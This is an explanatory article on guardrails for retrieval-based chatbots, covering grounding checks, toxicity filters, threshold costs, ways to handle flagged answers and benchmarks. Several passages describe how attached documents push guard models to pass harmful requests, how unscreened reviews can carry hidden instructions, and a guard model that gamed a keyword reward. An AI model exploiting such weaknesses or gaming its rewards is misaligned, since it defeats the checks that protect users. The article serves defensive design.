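Separate adapters make maintenance easier because the one for factuality can change without altering the one for harm. When IBM retrains a single model to improve its grounding check, every other verdict may shift, so a careful bank has to retest its hate filter as well. IBM Research reports that an adapter raised a small model's balanced accuracy from 51% to 84% at checking whether an answer follows instructions. The baseline was the same model using only a prompt, so the result doesn't show whether adapters are more accurate than training one model on several tasks jointly.

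These adapters can also run on the model that writes the answers, so the bank needs no separate guard model. With a variant called activated LoRA, the model can reuse its earlier processing of the documents, which saves time on long sources. But a checker and a chatbot built on the same base model may misread a document in the same way.

### Routing text through Amazon's filter

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails runs its content filters and its grounding check in one pipeline, though the two may use different models. The content filters need only a piece of text, but the grounding check needs the grounding source, the customer's question and the answer. According to AWS's guide, the source can be up to 100,000 characters long, the question up to 1,000 and the answer up to 5,000.

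In English, the limits are roughly 17,000 words for the source, 170 for the question and 800 for the answer. A fee list fits easily as a source. A customer's long email complaint may exceed the question limit, so the application would have to shorten it before the check. A long report would need to be split, which could separate related facts.

Unlike the content filters, the grounding check works only on output, because it compares the model's answer with the source. A bank can therefore block an abusive message before paying to generate an answer, but it has to pay for an answer before it can check whether that answer is grounded.

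Relevance is also harder to check than toxicity when an answer is streamed, meaning displayed while the model is still writing it. A filter can recognise a slur as soon as it appears, but it needs the whole answer to judge relevance, since a reply that opens with general remarks about checking accounts may still get to the fee. AWS warns that a customer may see an entire irrelevant answer before the filter flags it. The bank can hold the text back until the check is complete, but then the customer has to wait for the model to finish and the check to run.

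Developers label each block of text for Bedrock. A block labeled only as a grounding source goes through the grounding check and skips the other filters. If the developer also labels it "guard_content", it goes through the grounding check and the other filters.

The choice makes little difference for a fee list that the bank wrote itself, but a travel company's chatbot might answer from hotel reviews that anyone can post. If the developer has labelled the reviews only as a grounding source, the content filters don't check them for racist insults or hidden instructions to the model. The filters still check the chatbot's answer, so they may catch an insult if the model repeats it. The grounding check won't catch it, because the source supports an answer that repeats the insult accurately.

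Labelling every document for both the toxicity and grounding checks can cause acceptable questions to be blocked. A hospital's leaflet on overdoses may mention suicide and lethal quantities, and a self-harm filter could block a question because of the leaflet's text. The hospital's users would then not receive an accurate answer from a document the hospital had approved.

### How retrieved documents change safety verdicts

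Documents can also affect how a guard model judges the text around them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three versions of Llama Guard and on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general open-weight models from OpenAI that were prompted to act as guards.

The team collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven existing tests. For each one, a search program retrieved five passages from the English Wikipedia. Every guard then judged the request twice, once alone and once with the passages attached. The passages were meant to be harmless background, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The team's measure, the flip rate, is the share of cases in which it did not:

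flip rate = number of changed verdicts / number of cases

To test guards on outputs, the team gave eight language models the requests along with the passages and collected 54,179 answers. The guards judged each answer with and without the passages. The answer was identical both times, so only the passages could have changed the verdict.

| | Harmful requests | Answers to them |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
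| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% |

The last figure in the right-hand column comes from 150 flips, 30 for each guard, which the team labelled by hand because the answers had no correct labels. The share of harmful requests that the guards passed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests, changing its verdict on 24% of them, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. But it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers, so a bank can't assume that a guard reliable on inputs will also be reliable on outputs.

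A single passage caused most of the verdict changes, and adding more had only a modest effect. Random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts, but when judging answers, four of the five guards changed their verdicts somewhat less often with random passages than with relevant ones. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the changes.

The direction of the flips suggests a better explanation. She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that look dangerous. The guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but on average only a third of the changes were mistakes. Encyclopaedia text seems to push guards towards "safe", whatever the request. This reduces false flags on harmless questions but lets more harmful ones through. The team suggests that guards may associate informational text with safe content, or may fall back on "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

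Neither remedy the team tried worked well. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate in several cases, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were mistakes.

The study doesn't cover Granite Guardian or Bedrock, and other guards may be more stable. The passages all came from Wikipedia, which is more neutral in tone than many companies' documents. The risk still matters in practice because many RAG applications paste the retrieved passages and the customer's question into one prompt. A developer who sends that whole prompt to a toxicity check unintentionally recreates the experiment's conditions.

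The obvious precaution is to send the toxicity check only the customer's original question and the answer, and to send the documents only to the grounding check. Granite Guardian's template already separates them this way, as long as the developer doesn't paste documents into the user's message. In Bedrock, labelling the documents only as a grounding source has a similar effect but leaves them unscreened. A travel company could screen each hotel review separately before the chatbot uses it, which would keep the reviews from affecting the verdict on the answer, though She and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

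### Checking a tool call against its specification

An AI agent produces calls to software tools as well as text. Granite Guardian also checks these calls for "function-calling hallucination", which IBM defines as a call with errors of syntax or meaning, judged by the user's request and the available tool. The equivalent of the fee list is the tool's specification, which names each field and the kind of value it takes.

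In IBM's example, a user wants the first 15 comments on video 456789123. The specification has a field "aweme_id" for the video's ID and a field "count" for the number of comments, up to 30. The model puts the right video ID in a field it made up, "video_id". The other calls in this table are hypothetical.

| Call | Fits the specification? | Fits the request? |
|---|---|---|
| video_id 456789123, count 15 | No, there is no such field | Yes, apart from the field's name |
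| aweme_id 456789123, count 50 | No, the maximum is 30 | No |
| aweme_id 456789123, count 20 | Yes | No |
| aweme_id 456789132, count 15 | Yes | No, two digits are swapped |

The invented field could lead the agent to summarise the wrong discussion. The specification gives "aweme_id" a default value, the ID of another video. If the tool ignores unknown fields instead of rejecting them, it could return that video's comments.

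An ordinary program can check field names and types against a specification, faster than a language model and without guessing. It can also enforce the maximum of 30 if the developer has entered it as a formal limit, though in IBM's example it appears only in a written description. A call that fits the specification but not the request, such as a bank agent's correctly formatted payment to the wrong account, is harder to catch because the checker has to work out what the user wanted.

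The specification is usually a more reliable reference than a rate sheet because the tool itself follows it. But a bank's copy of the specification can go out of date if the developer renames a field, and a checker would then flag correct calls and pass broken ones.

In IBM's results, planted errors again seem easier to catch than natural ones. Version 3.1 had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88 on two datasets in which a language model had inserted the errors. Its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of mistakes that tool-calling models had made. On a different test, version 4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, a clear improvement on 3.1's 0.64. But an agent may make dozens of calls in one task, and version 4.1 could miss an error or raise a false flag on any of them.

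Timing also matters more for tool calls than for text. After the model writes a wrong sentence, a bank can still replace it with a notice that it was blocked, but the bank has to finish checking a payment before the tool runs.

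## Thresholds, false flags and what happens to a flagged answer

A grounding score affects customers only after the operator has set a threshold and decided what to do with answers that fall below it. AWS lets operators set the grounding and relevance thresholds anywhere from 0 to 0.99, but not at 1, which would block every answer. For conversations and answers that involve reasoning, AWS suggests starting at 0.7 on the Standard tier.

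A threshold of 0.7 is a point on the checker's own scale, and an answer that scores above it isn't necessarily at least 70% likely to be grounded. AWS's guide gives no error rates for this threshold, so the bank has to measure from its own chats how many good answers score below 0.7 and how many answers with invented fees score above it.

The right threshold may also change during a conversation. Caylent's *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a legal chatbot whose grounding scores fell as chats grew longer, even when its answers were well supported and the filter received all the earlier messages and documents. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, gives no figures. AWS says that its Classic tier doesn't support conversational use, so the Standard tier may do better. A bank that tests its threshold only on single questions may block more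 good answers late in a chat.

### A day with 10,000 answers

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 4% of them ungrounded, and the checker is right 76% of the time on both kinds of answer. (IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 76% on LLM-AggreFact.)

- Of the 400 ungrounded answers, the checker flags 304 and misses 96.
- Of the 9,600 grounded answers, it passes 7,296 and flags 2,304.

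The bank gets 2,608 flags, and about 12% of them are right. The filter reduces the share of errors among the answers it passes from 4% to 1.3%, but it flags nearly a quarter of the correct answers to do so.

If b is the base rate, c the share of violations caught and f the share of acceptable answers flagged, then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The table varies the base rate and the checker.

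| Ungrounded answers | Checker's accuracy on both kinds | Errors caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 76 of 100 | 2,376 | 3% |
| 4% | 76% | 304 of 400 | 2,304 | 12% |
| 20% | 76% | 1,520 of 2,000 | 1,920 | 44% |
| 4% | 90% | 360 of 400 | 960 | 27% |
| 4% | 99% | 396 of 400 | 96 | 80% |

When a chatbot improves, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false. If the bank switches to a model that hallucinates a quarter as often, there will be far fewer errors to catch but slightly more false flags, so the bank should test its threshold again after every upgrade. If 4% of answers contain errors and the checker catches 76% of them, it can flag no more than about 3% of good answers if at least half its flags are to be right.

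### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Whether 2,304 false flags are too many depends on what the 304 caught errors would have cost. Let M be the cost of a missed error, F the cost of a false flag and p the probability that a particular answer is ungrounded. Passing the answer has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If a flag prevents the whole cost of an error, the bank should flag the answer when

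p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false flag costs the bank $1, because some customers phone instead, and an unflagged wrong fee costs it $20 in refunds and complaints. The bank should then flag any answer whose chance of being wrong is above 1/21, or about 5%. That includes an answer that is 90% likely to be correct.

A checker's score usually isn't p. To convert the score to p, people have to label a sample of the bank's own answers and count how many at each score were ungrounded. The bank can also skip the conversion and calculate the total cost at several thresholds. The table shows these totals for the same 10,000 answers, using made-up error rates and again assuming that a false flag costs $1.

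| Grounding threshold | Errors missed | Good answers flagged | Total if a miss costs $5 | Total if a miss costs $20 | Total if a miss costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 0 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 480 | $1,480 | $4,480 | $10,480 |
| 0.7 | 96 | 2,304 | $2,784 | $4,224 | $7,104 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 4,800 | $5,000 | $5,600 | $6,800 |

The best threshold depends on how much a miss costs. When a miss costs $5, a threshold of 0.7 is worse than no filter. That threshold pays for itself only if a miss costs more than 7.6 times as much as a false flag (2,304 / 304).

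### Why toxicity and error need different thresholds

The same formula gives very different cut-offs for different kinds of content. If a false flag costs $1 and letting a threat through costs $1,000, the bank should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a threat. With the same $1 false flag, the cut-off is about 5% for a fee error that costs $20 and 91% for a wrong film date that costs 10 cents.

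A toxicity filter can also produce far fewer false flags than the grounding checker. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a threat, and the filter catches 95% of threats and flags 0.1% of clean answers. Only about 9% of its flags would be right, a lower share than for the grounding checker. But it would raise 10 false flags a day, compared with the grounding checker's 2,304, so the bank can use a strict setting.

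Amazon uses separate scales for the two checks. The operator sets a filter strength of none, low, medium or high for each category, such as hate or violence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A low-strength filter blocks only content that the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, and a high-strength filter also blocks medium- and low-confidence content. Like Granite Guardian's score, these confidence levels measure likelihood, not severity, so a low-strength filter can block a mild but obvious insult and miss a veiled threat.

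A single grounding threshold also applies the same standard to an answer that gives the wrong film date and an answer that recommends an overdose. A hospital could use a stricter threshold for questions about medicines than for questions about parking, but it would first need a way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### Logging without acting

The cost of a false flag also depends on what the filter does next.

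| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Customer gets the error | Customer gets the good answer |
| Block | Customer gets no answer | Customer gets no answer |
| Warn | Customer gets the error with a warning | Customer may doubt a good answer |
| Remove the claim | Customer gets the rest of the answer | Customer loses a correct claim |
| Regenerate | Customer waits for a new answer, which may also be wrong | Customer waits for a new answer, which may be worse |
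| Correct | Customer gets a version that matches the source | Customer may get a correct claim rewritten |
| Send to a person | Customer waits for an employee to fix the error | Customer waits for no benefit |

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls logging "detect mode". The filter records what it finds and delivers the answer unchanged. AWS added the mode in April 2025 so that operators could try out a configuration before it affected customers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025).

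People still have to decide which flags in the log are right. They also have to read answers that the filter passed to find the errors it missed. In the 10,000-answer example, one passed answer in 77 is wrong, so a sample of 1,000 passed answers would contain only about 13 errors. A small bank may need weeks of labelling to estimate the filter's miss rate.

Logging is a sensible first stage, but it doesn't protect anyone. If the bank delivers a flagged answer anyway, the record could become evidence in court.

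### Blocking the answer

Blocking stops every error that the checker catches, but in the example it also withholds correct answers from 2,304 customers a day. The message they see instead can make this worse. Bedrock's settings allow only one message for blocked outputs, whichever policy blocked them, so a customer who asked about a credit card fee could see a message written for hate speech.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to refusals. In the study, 480 people rated 3,840 chatbot replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as a request for classic jokes. The replies ranged from "I can't answer that" to a full answer. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what the person expected,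 and hardly at all on whether the person's assigned motive was innocent.

None of the replies was a blocked hallucination, so the figures may not apply to a bank. The finding about expectations probably does, because someone who asks a bank about its fees expects an answer.

The best-rated kind of refusal isn't a good model for the bank, though. Zheng and colleagues designed it to be vague and not to mention that anything was withheld, but a customer needs to know that the answer is missing. "Our fee list doesn't cover credit card transaction charges" would be more honest, and the bank could add a phone number.

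### Warning the user

A warning leaves the decision to the customer, so it works only if customers pay attention to it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Most participants also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence or its sources.

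Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5, on a scale starting at 1, and wrong ones at 3.63. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the warning lowered perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points.

The type of indicator stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was right, which isn't surprising because they no longer needed a hint. A more important limitation is that the team assigned confidence levels regardless of accuracy, so the experiment measured how much people respond to a label, not how much an accurate one would help them. Participants also judged a screenshot and had nothing at stake.

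General disclaimers have an even weaker record. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin's review of studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found weak and mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. More specific help looked better. Describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task, and citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. But explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

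A useful warning would name the doubtful claim and link to the source, as in "The fee list doesn't mention a student discount." This requires a checker that scores each claim separately. Such a warning can also mislead readers when the checker is wrong. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

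The absence of a warning can also mislead people. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." If the bank puts warnings on 2,608 answers, customers may treat the other 7,392 as verified, even though 96 of them are ungrounded.

False warnings could also make customers distrust the chatbot altogether, though actual errors don't seem to have that effect. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a study of 192 people, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found that people who had experienced hallucinations adjusted their trust to the situation, including the stakes, rather than becoming mistrustful across the board.

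### Removing unsupported claims

A filter that scores claims separately can delete the unsupported ones and deliver the rest. In the earlier answer about the checking account, it would delete the student discount and keep the two costs. Deletion is riskier when one claim qualifies another. If an answer says that transfers are free but that international ones cost 1%, and the filter wrongly deletes the second part, the customer reads only that transfers are free, which the filter approved but which is misleading without the exception.

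Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much text a strict filter deletes. They chose the threshold by a method called split conformal calibration:

1. Collect n practice questions, and label every claim in the answers as supported or not.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would delete all of its unsupported claims.
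3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest. If α is the share of answers that may still contain an unsupported claim, use the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 30 practice questions and α = 0.05, the position is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the filter uses the strictest threshold that any of the 30 answers needed. If new questions resemble the practice ones and the labels are right, at least 95% of the filtered answers should contain no unsupported claims.

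Across three datasets and two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, the filter raised the share of answers without unsupported claims from 56–76% to 96–97%. But it kept only 4–31% of the claims and left 49–90% of answers empty. Empty answers count as having no unsupported claims. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini answering real search queries, about 10% of answers had any text left, and 28% of those still contained an unsupported claim.

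Some of the loss comes from a weak checker. Rehman and Yeh scored a claim by how similar its wording and topic were to a retrieved document, so "the fee is $10" and "the fee is $12" would probably get almost the same score. An entailment model should reduce the loss. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee broke down when new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the team added distracting material. A bank that calibrated its filter on questions about fees couldn't rely on it for questions about mortgages.

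Removal can also damage good answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a repair system that edited 83.5% of the 176 answers RAGTruth's annotators had marked as free of hallucinations. When it could only delete, it removed an average of 2.69 claims per edited answer. Some of these deletions may have been right, because later audits found that the annotators had missed many hallucinations. Methods that did more than delete kept more of the text but left more hallucinations in it.

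### Generating a new answer

The filter can instead send the question back to the chatbot for another attempt, which adds the time needed to generate and check a new answer. Retrying may help when the checker flagged a good answer because of an odd phrase. If a checker wrongly flags 24% of good answers and its mistakes are independent, it will flag three good attempts in a row 1.4% of the time (0.24³).

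But retries also give errors more chances to get through. Suppose the fee list doesn't contain the answer and the chatbot makes one up every time. The checker misses 24% of ungrounded answers, so the probability that it passes at least one of three attempts is

1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56

Allowing three attempts would more than double the miss rate on such questions, from 24% to 56%. The real increase would be smaller if the checker flagged the same invention each time. A bank should still limit retries, and after the last one the chatbot should say that it doesn't have the information.

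A model may revise a flagged answer better if it is told what was wrong as well as that the answer was flagged. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had Llama 2 7B revise 450 of its own answers using feedback from a hallucination detector. According to another detector, 29 answers went from hallucinated to clean when the feedback gave only the verdict, and 36 did when it also explained which words were at fault. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models probably make better use of such feedback.

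### Correcting the answer to match the source

Microsoft's groundedness check can rewrite an answer as well as flag it. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, says customers had asked what they could do with flagged content besides block it. When the check finds an ungrounded sentence, it sends a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source. If the sentence is unrelated to the source, the system may delete it. Otherwise the model rewrites it to agree with the source, and the user sees only the result. The post adds that filtering alone can leave text incoherent.

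Microsoft's documentation, which still labels the correction feature a preview, gives the example of a medical summary in which the patient is named Kevin, although the name in the source is Jane. The feature changes Kevin to Jane, which prevents a dangerous mix-up if the source is right.

But the system can detect only that the two names differ. If the patient is Kevin and someone attached Jane's file by mistake, the correction replaces the right name with the wrong one. Blocking the answer would have left the doctor without a summary, which might have led someone to look at the file. The corrected summary instead reads fluently and will pass any later grounding check against the same file.

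In another of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The correction leaves out the date, so the customer can't tell how old the rate is. In the earlier example of the bank's outdated rate sheet, the same process would change a correct 3.5% to 4%.

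Microsoft has acknowledged part of this limitation, saying that the tool makes answers more reliable but not perfect (The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*). Researchers quoted after the launch warned that it could give users a false sense of trust (Digital Watch's *Microsoft unveils tool to fix AI hallucinations amid expert concerns*).

The cardiology system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* shows how well correction can work with good sources. Its audit found 59 distinct hallucinations. The system fully corrected 38 and narrowed the claim in 8, but 4 of the corrections caused harm themselves. Most of the rest remained unresolved. Of the 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7%) contained a genuine error.

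The final answers contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of which were introduced by the corrections. Another 27 claims in the final answers were rewrites of correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. An evaluation of only the chatbot's first answers would have missed both problems. A bank that uses correction should therefore test the final text and keep the original so that employees can compare the two.

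### Sending the answer to a person

An employee can notice that a rate sheet is out of date or that a file belongs to another patient, which none of the automatic responses above can do reliably. But reviewing the 2,608 flags in the example at three minutes each would take 130 hours a day, or 16 full-time employees. They would find one real error in every eight or nine answers they read. People who see so many false flags may start approving answers without reading them closely.

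Sending employees only the answers that two checkers both flag could shorten the queue. If the second checker were also right 76% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, employees would get 784 flags instead of 2,608, and 29% of those flags would be right. But the number of missed errors would rise from 96 to 169. Checkers trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. Human review makes the most sense where errors are expensive and customers already expect to wait, as with loan applications.

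### Advising the model before it answers

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, GuardAdvisor, that intervenes before the chatbot answers. GuardAdvisor labels the user's question and writes a short explanation. If it finds a concern, the system adds the explanation to the question before passing it to the chatbot, which answers under its own rules. A conventional guard would instead replace the answer with a refusal.

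GuardAdvisor has two main labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and a harmless question can carry a note about honesty or robustness. Honesty notes are for questions that could lead a model to make up an answer, such as a request for live weather in Paris when the model has no internet access. Robustness notes are for typos and other noise. The risk of hallucination is therefore covered by a note on a harmless question, not by a harm category.

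The team built a dataset of more than 208,000 questions from over 55 public datasets. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations, and GPT-4o-mini removed examples where the label and the explanation didn't match. Two people then checked 128 examples and agreed with all but one. Only about 2.5% of the training questions concern honesty.

The first stage of training taught a 7-billion-parameter guard model to imitate these examples, which made it too cautious. It recognised 97.8% of harmful questions but only 69.0% of harmless ones. The second stage rewarded the guard when a language model judged both its label and its explanation to be correct. An earlier reward based on keywords had failed because the guard could earn it by writing "harmless" above an explanation of why the question was harmful.

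| Guard | Harmless questions classified correctly | Harmful questions classified correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% | 76.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 92.1% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o used as an advisor | 95.4% | 87.4% | 91.4% |

GuardAdvisor misses more harmful questions than the other dedicated guards but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. If these rates held for 10,000 questions of which 1% were harmful, it would catch 86 of the 100 harmful questions and wrongly flag about 490 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 would catch 96 and wrongly flag about 4,250. A mistaken note also does less damage than a mistaken refusal, because the customer still gets an answer.

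To test the advice, the team had a language model judge GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without it. On honesty questions, the advised answer won 68.8% of the time and the original 28.0%. On noisy questions, the figures were 63.1% and 34.3%. The judge's instructions put admitting limitations ahead of giving a correct answer, so the honesty result doesn't mean that the advised answers contained fewer false claims. Bad advice can also make answers worse, as when GPT-4o wrote the advice for noisy questions and the original answers won 59.1% of the time.

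GuardAdvisor adds little delay, taking less than 5% of the time the answering model took. In a simulation, total response time rose by 2% to 3% when one question in 1,000 was harmful and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was. The simulation varied only the share of harmful questions, so a service that receives many questions needing honesty notes might see longer delays.

Advice is weaker than a block because the chatbot can ignore it. Huang and colleagues prove that advice adds at most β to the risk under a hard refusal, where β is the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer despite the advice. They argue that β should be very small because a specific explanation makes a refusal more likely. An operator would still have to measure β, and by the paper's formula, 1,000 tests without a failure would only establish with 95% confidence that it is below about 4.3%. For dangerous requests,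 an operator can force a refusal, which makes the system as safe as a conventional guard but gives up the benefit of advice.

GuardAdvisor inspects questions rather than finished answers and doesn't compare anything with a source document. "Do students pay the monthly fee?" is a harmless question with no obvious trap, so the guard would probably pass it without a note. If the chatbot then invented a student discount, the bank would still need a grounding checker to catch it.

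## Measuring a filter that covers both error and harm

A bank that runs toxicity and grounding checks in one product will ideally want a single score for how well the product works. But researchers test the two checks on separate benchmarks, whose contents differ so much that an average of the scores means little.

### What the benchmarks contain

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 labelled messages that people sent to a free chatbot called Vicuna. The labels cover each user's opening message but not the chatbot's reply, so ToxicChat tests only the input side of a filter. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions written to provoke unsafe answers, each answered several times by a small language model, Alpaca-7B. More than 70 people labelled the results, judging each question and answer as a pair. A pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of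 14 harm categories, so a responsible answer can make a pair safe even if the question is alarming.

For groundedness, *TRUE* (2022) combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a text was consistent with a source. The table also includes LLM-AggreFact, the dataset collection from *MiniCheck*.

| | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | TRUE | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One user message | A question with its answer | A text with its source | A claim with its document |
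| Share of violations | 7% | 55% | 55% (18% to 90% by dataset) | 40% (10% to 77% by dataset) |
| Origin of the text | Real users | A language model answering provocative questions | Mostly claims written by people and altered sentences, plus some model output | Mostly unaltered model output |

The overall figures for TRUE and LLM-AggreFact are weighted by size. One dataset of claims about Wikipedia edits supplies 60% of TRUE's examples.

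These differences affect the scores. A checker that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable examples on every benchmark would have an F1 of 0.51 with ToxicChat's share of violations and 0.85 with BeaverTails's. AUC and balanced accuracy don't depend on the share of violations, but they do depend on how hard the examples are. The similar AUCs that Padhi and colleagues report for harm and groundedness therefore don't show that Granite Guardian is about equally good at both tasks.

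Even two toxicity benchmarks may not be interchangeable. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on six older toxicity datasets combined, and it reached an F1 of 0.427 on ToxicChat. The same model reached 0.721 when trained on ToxicChat's own examples. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, probably because people phrase requests to a chatbot differently from posts on social media.

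Real conversations contain a different share of violations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, OpenAI's moderation tool marked 2.9% of users' messages and 3.2% of the models' replies as toxic. A second detector gave substantially different rates, so these figures depend on the detector used.

BeaverTails also mixes error with harm, since one of its 14 categories is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. But reducing error can increase harm. Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for methamphetamine instructions, where an accurate and thorough answer is helpful but extremely harmful. An evaluation that simply adds up violations would rate an incorrect recipe as worse than a correct one, because it counts the error as well as the harm, even though the correct recipe is more useful to a drug maker.

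### What one violation rate hides

Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers from the bank's chatbot are toxic and another 400 are ungrounded, for a pooled violation rate of 4.2%. The bank then updates the chatbot, and of the next 10,000 answers, 100 are toxic and another 200 are ungrounded. The pooled rate has fallen to 3.0%, even though toxic answers are now five times as common.

The update helped only if a toxic answer is less than 2.5 times as bad as an ungrounded one. If w is that ratio, the weighted total goes from 20w + 400 to 100w + 200, which is a decrease only when w is below 2.5. A pooled rate sets w to 1. At the earlier example's costs of $1,000 for a threat and $20 for a wrong fee, w is 50, and the total cost rises from $28,000 to $104,000. The weights should also vary within each category, because a wrong film date and a dosage that would cause an overdose both count as ungrounded.

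The bank's log makes the rise in toxicity even harder to spot, because it records flags rather than violations. At the error rates in the earlier examples, the first 10,000 answers would produce 29 toxicity flags and 2,608 groundedness flags. A fivefold rise in toxic answers would add only 76 flags, or 3% of the total.

The improvement in groundedness may not be real either. A grounding checker works only on answers that come with a source. If the update broke the document search for half the questions, the bank found the 200 ungrounded answers among only 5,000 it could check. The rate among those answers would still be 4%, and nobody would know how many of the other 5,000 were wrong.

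A report that kept these figures apart would look like this, again using the earlier error rates:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Answers with a source to check against | 100% | 50% |
| Ungrounded, among answers with a source | 4% | 4% |
| Cost of known violations | $28,000 | $104,000 |
| Grounded answers wrongly flagged | 24% | 24% |
| Clean answers wrongly flagged as toxic | 0.1% | 0.1% |
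| Pooled violation rate | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Only the last row suggests an improvement.

To fill in this table, the bank needs people to label a sample of answers, which is expensive because toxic answers are rare. A random sample of 200 answers would contain no toxic ones 67% of the time before the update and 13% of the time after it. Lin and colleagues, who had a similar problem, used Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective, to set aside messages with very low scores, which saved about 60% of the labelling. In a trial, this method missed one of 48 toxic messages. The bank could do the same for toxicity, but it would need a separate sample for groundedness.

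### Scoring well by saying less

A chatbot can raise its groundedness score without becoming more useful. It can paste the whole fee list, reply that fees vary, or refuse to answer. In the earlier experiment on deleting unsupported claims, even empty answers counted as successes.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a test from Google that screens out evasive answers. Each task gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a long answer, which the document must fully support. Other language models grade the answer and mark it inaccurate if even one claim that needs support lacks it. They also mark it inaccurate if it doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports every claim.

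*The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded, but it fails because it gives no reasons. The screen is less useful against copying, since an answer that pastes in the right page could pass both checks.

The second version of the test, from December 2025, uses the same tasks with new judges. Google also averages the result with scores from three other factuality tests, which cover images, recall and web search.

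| Model | Grounding | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost seven points on average but is about five points worse at grounding. The average hides that decline, much like the bank's pooled rate. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the suite with an average of 67.7%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter. A bank can't tell from that average whether the newer model is any better at sticking to a fee list.

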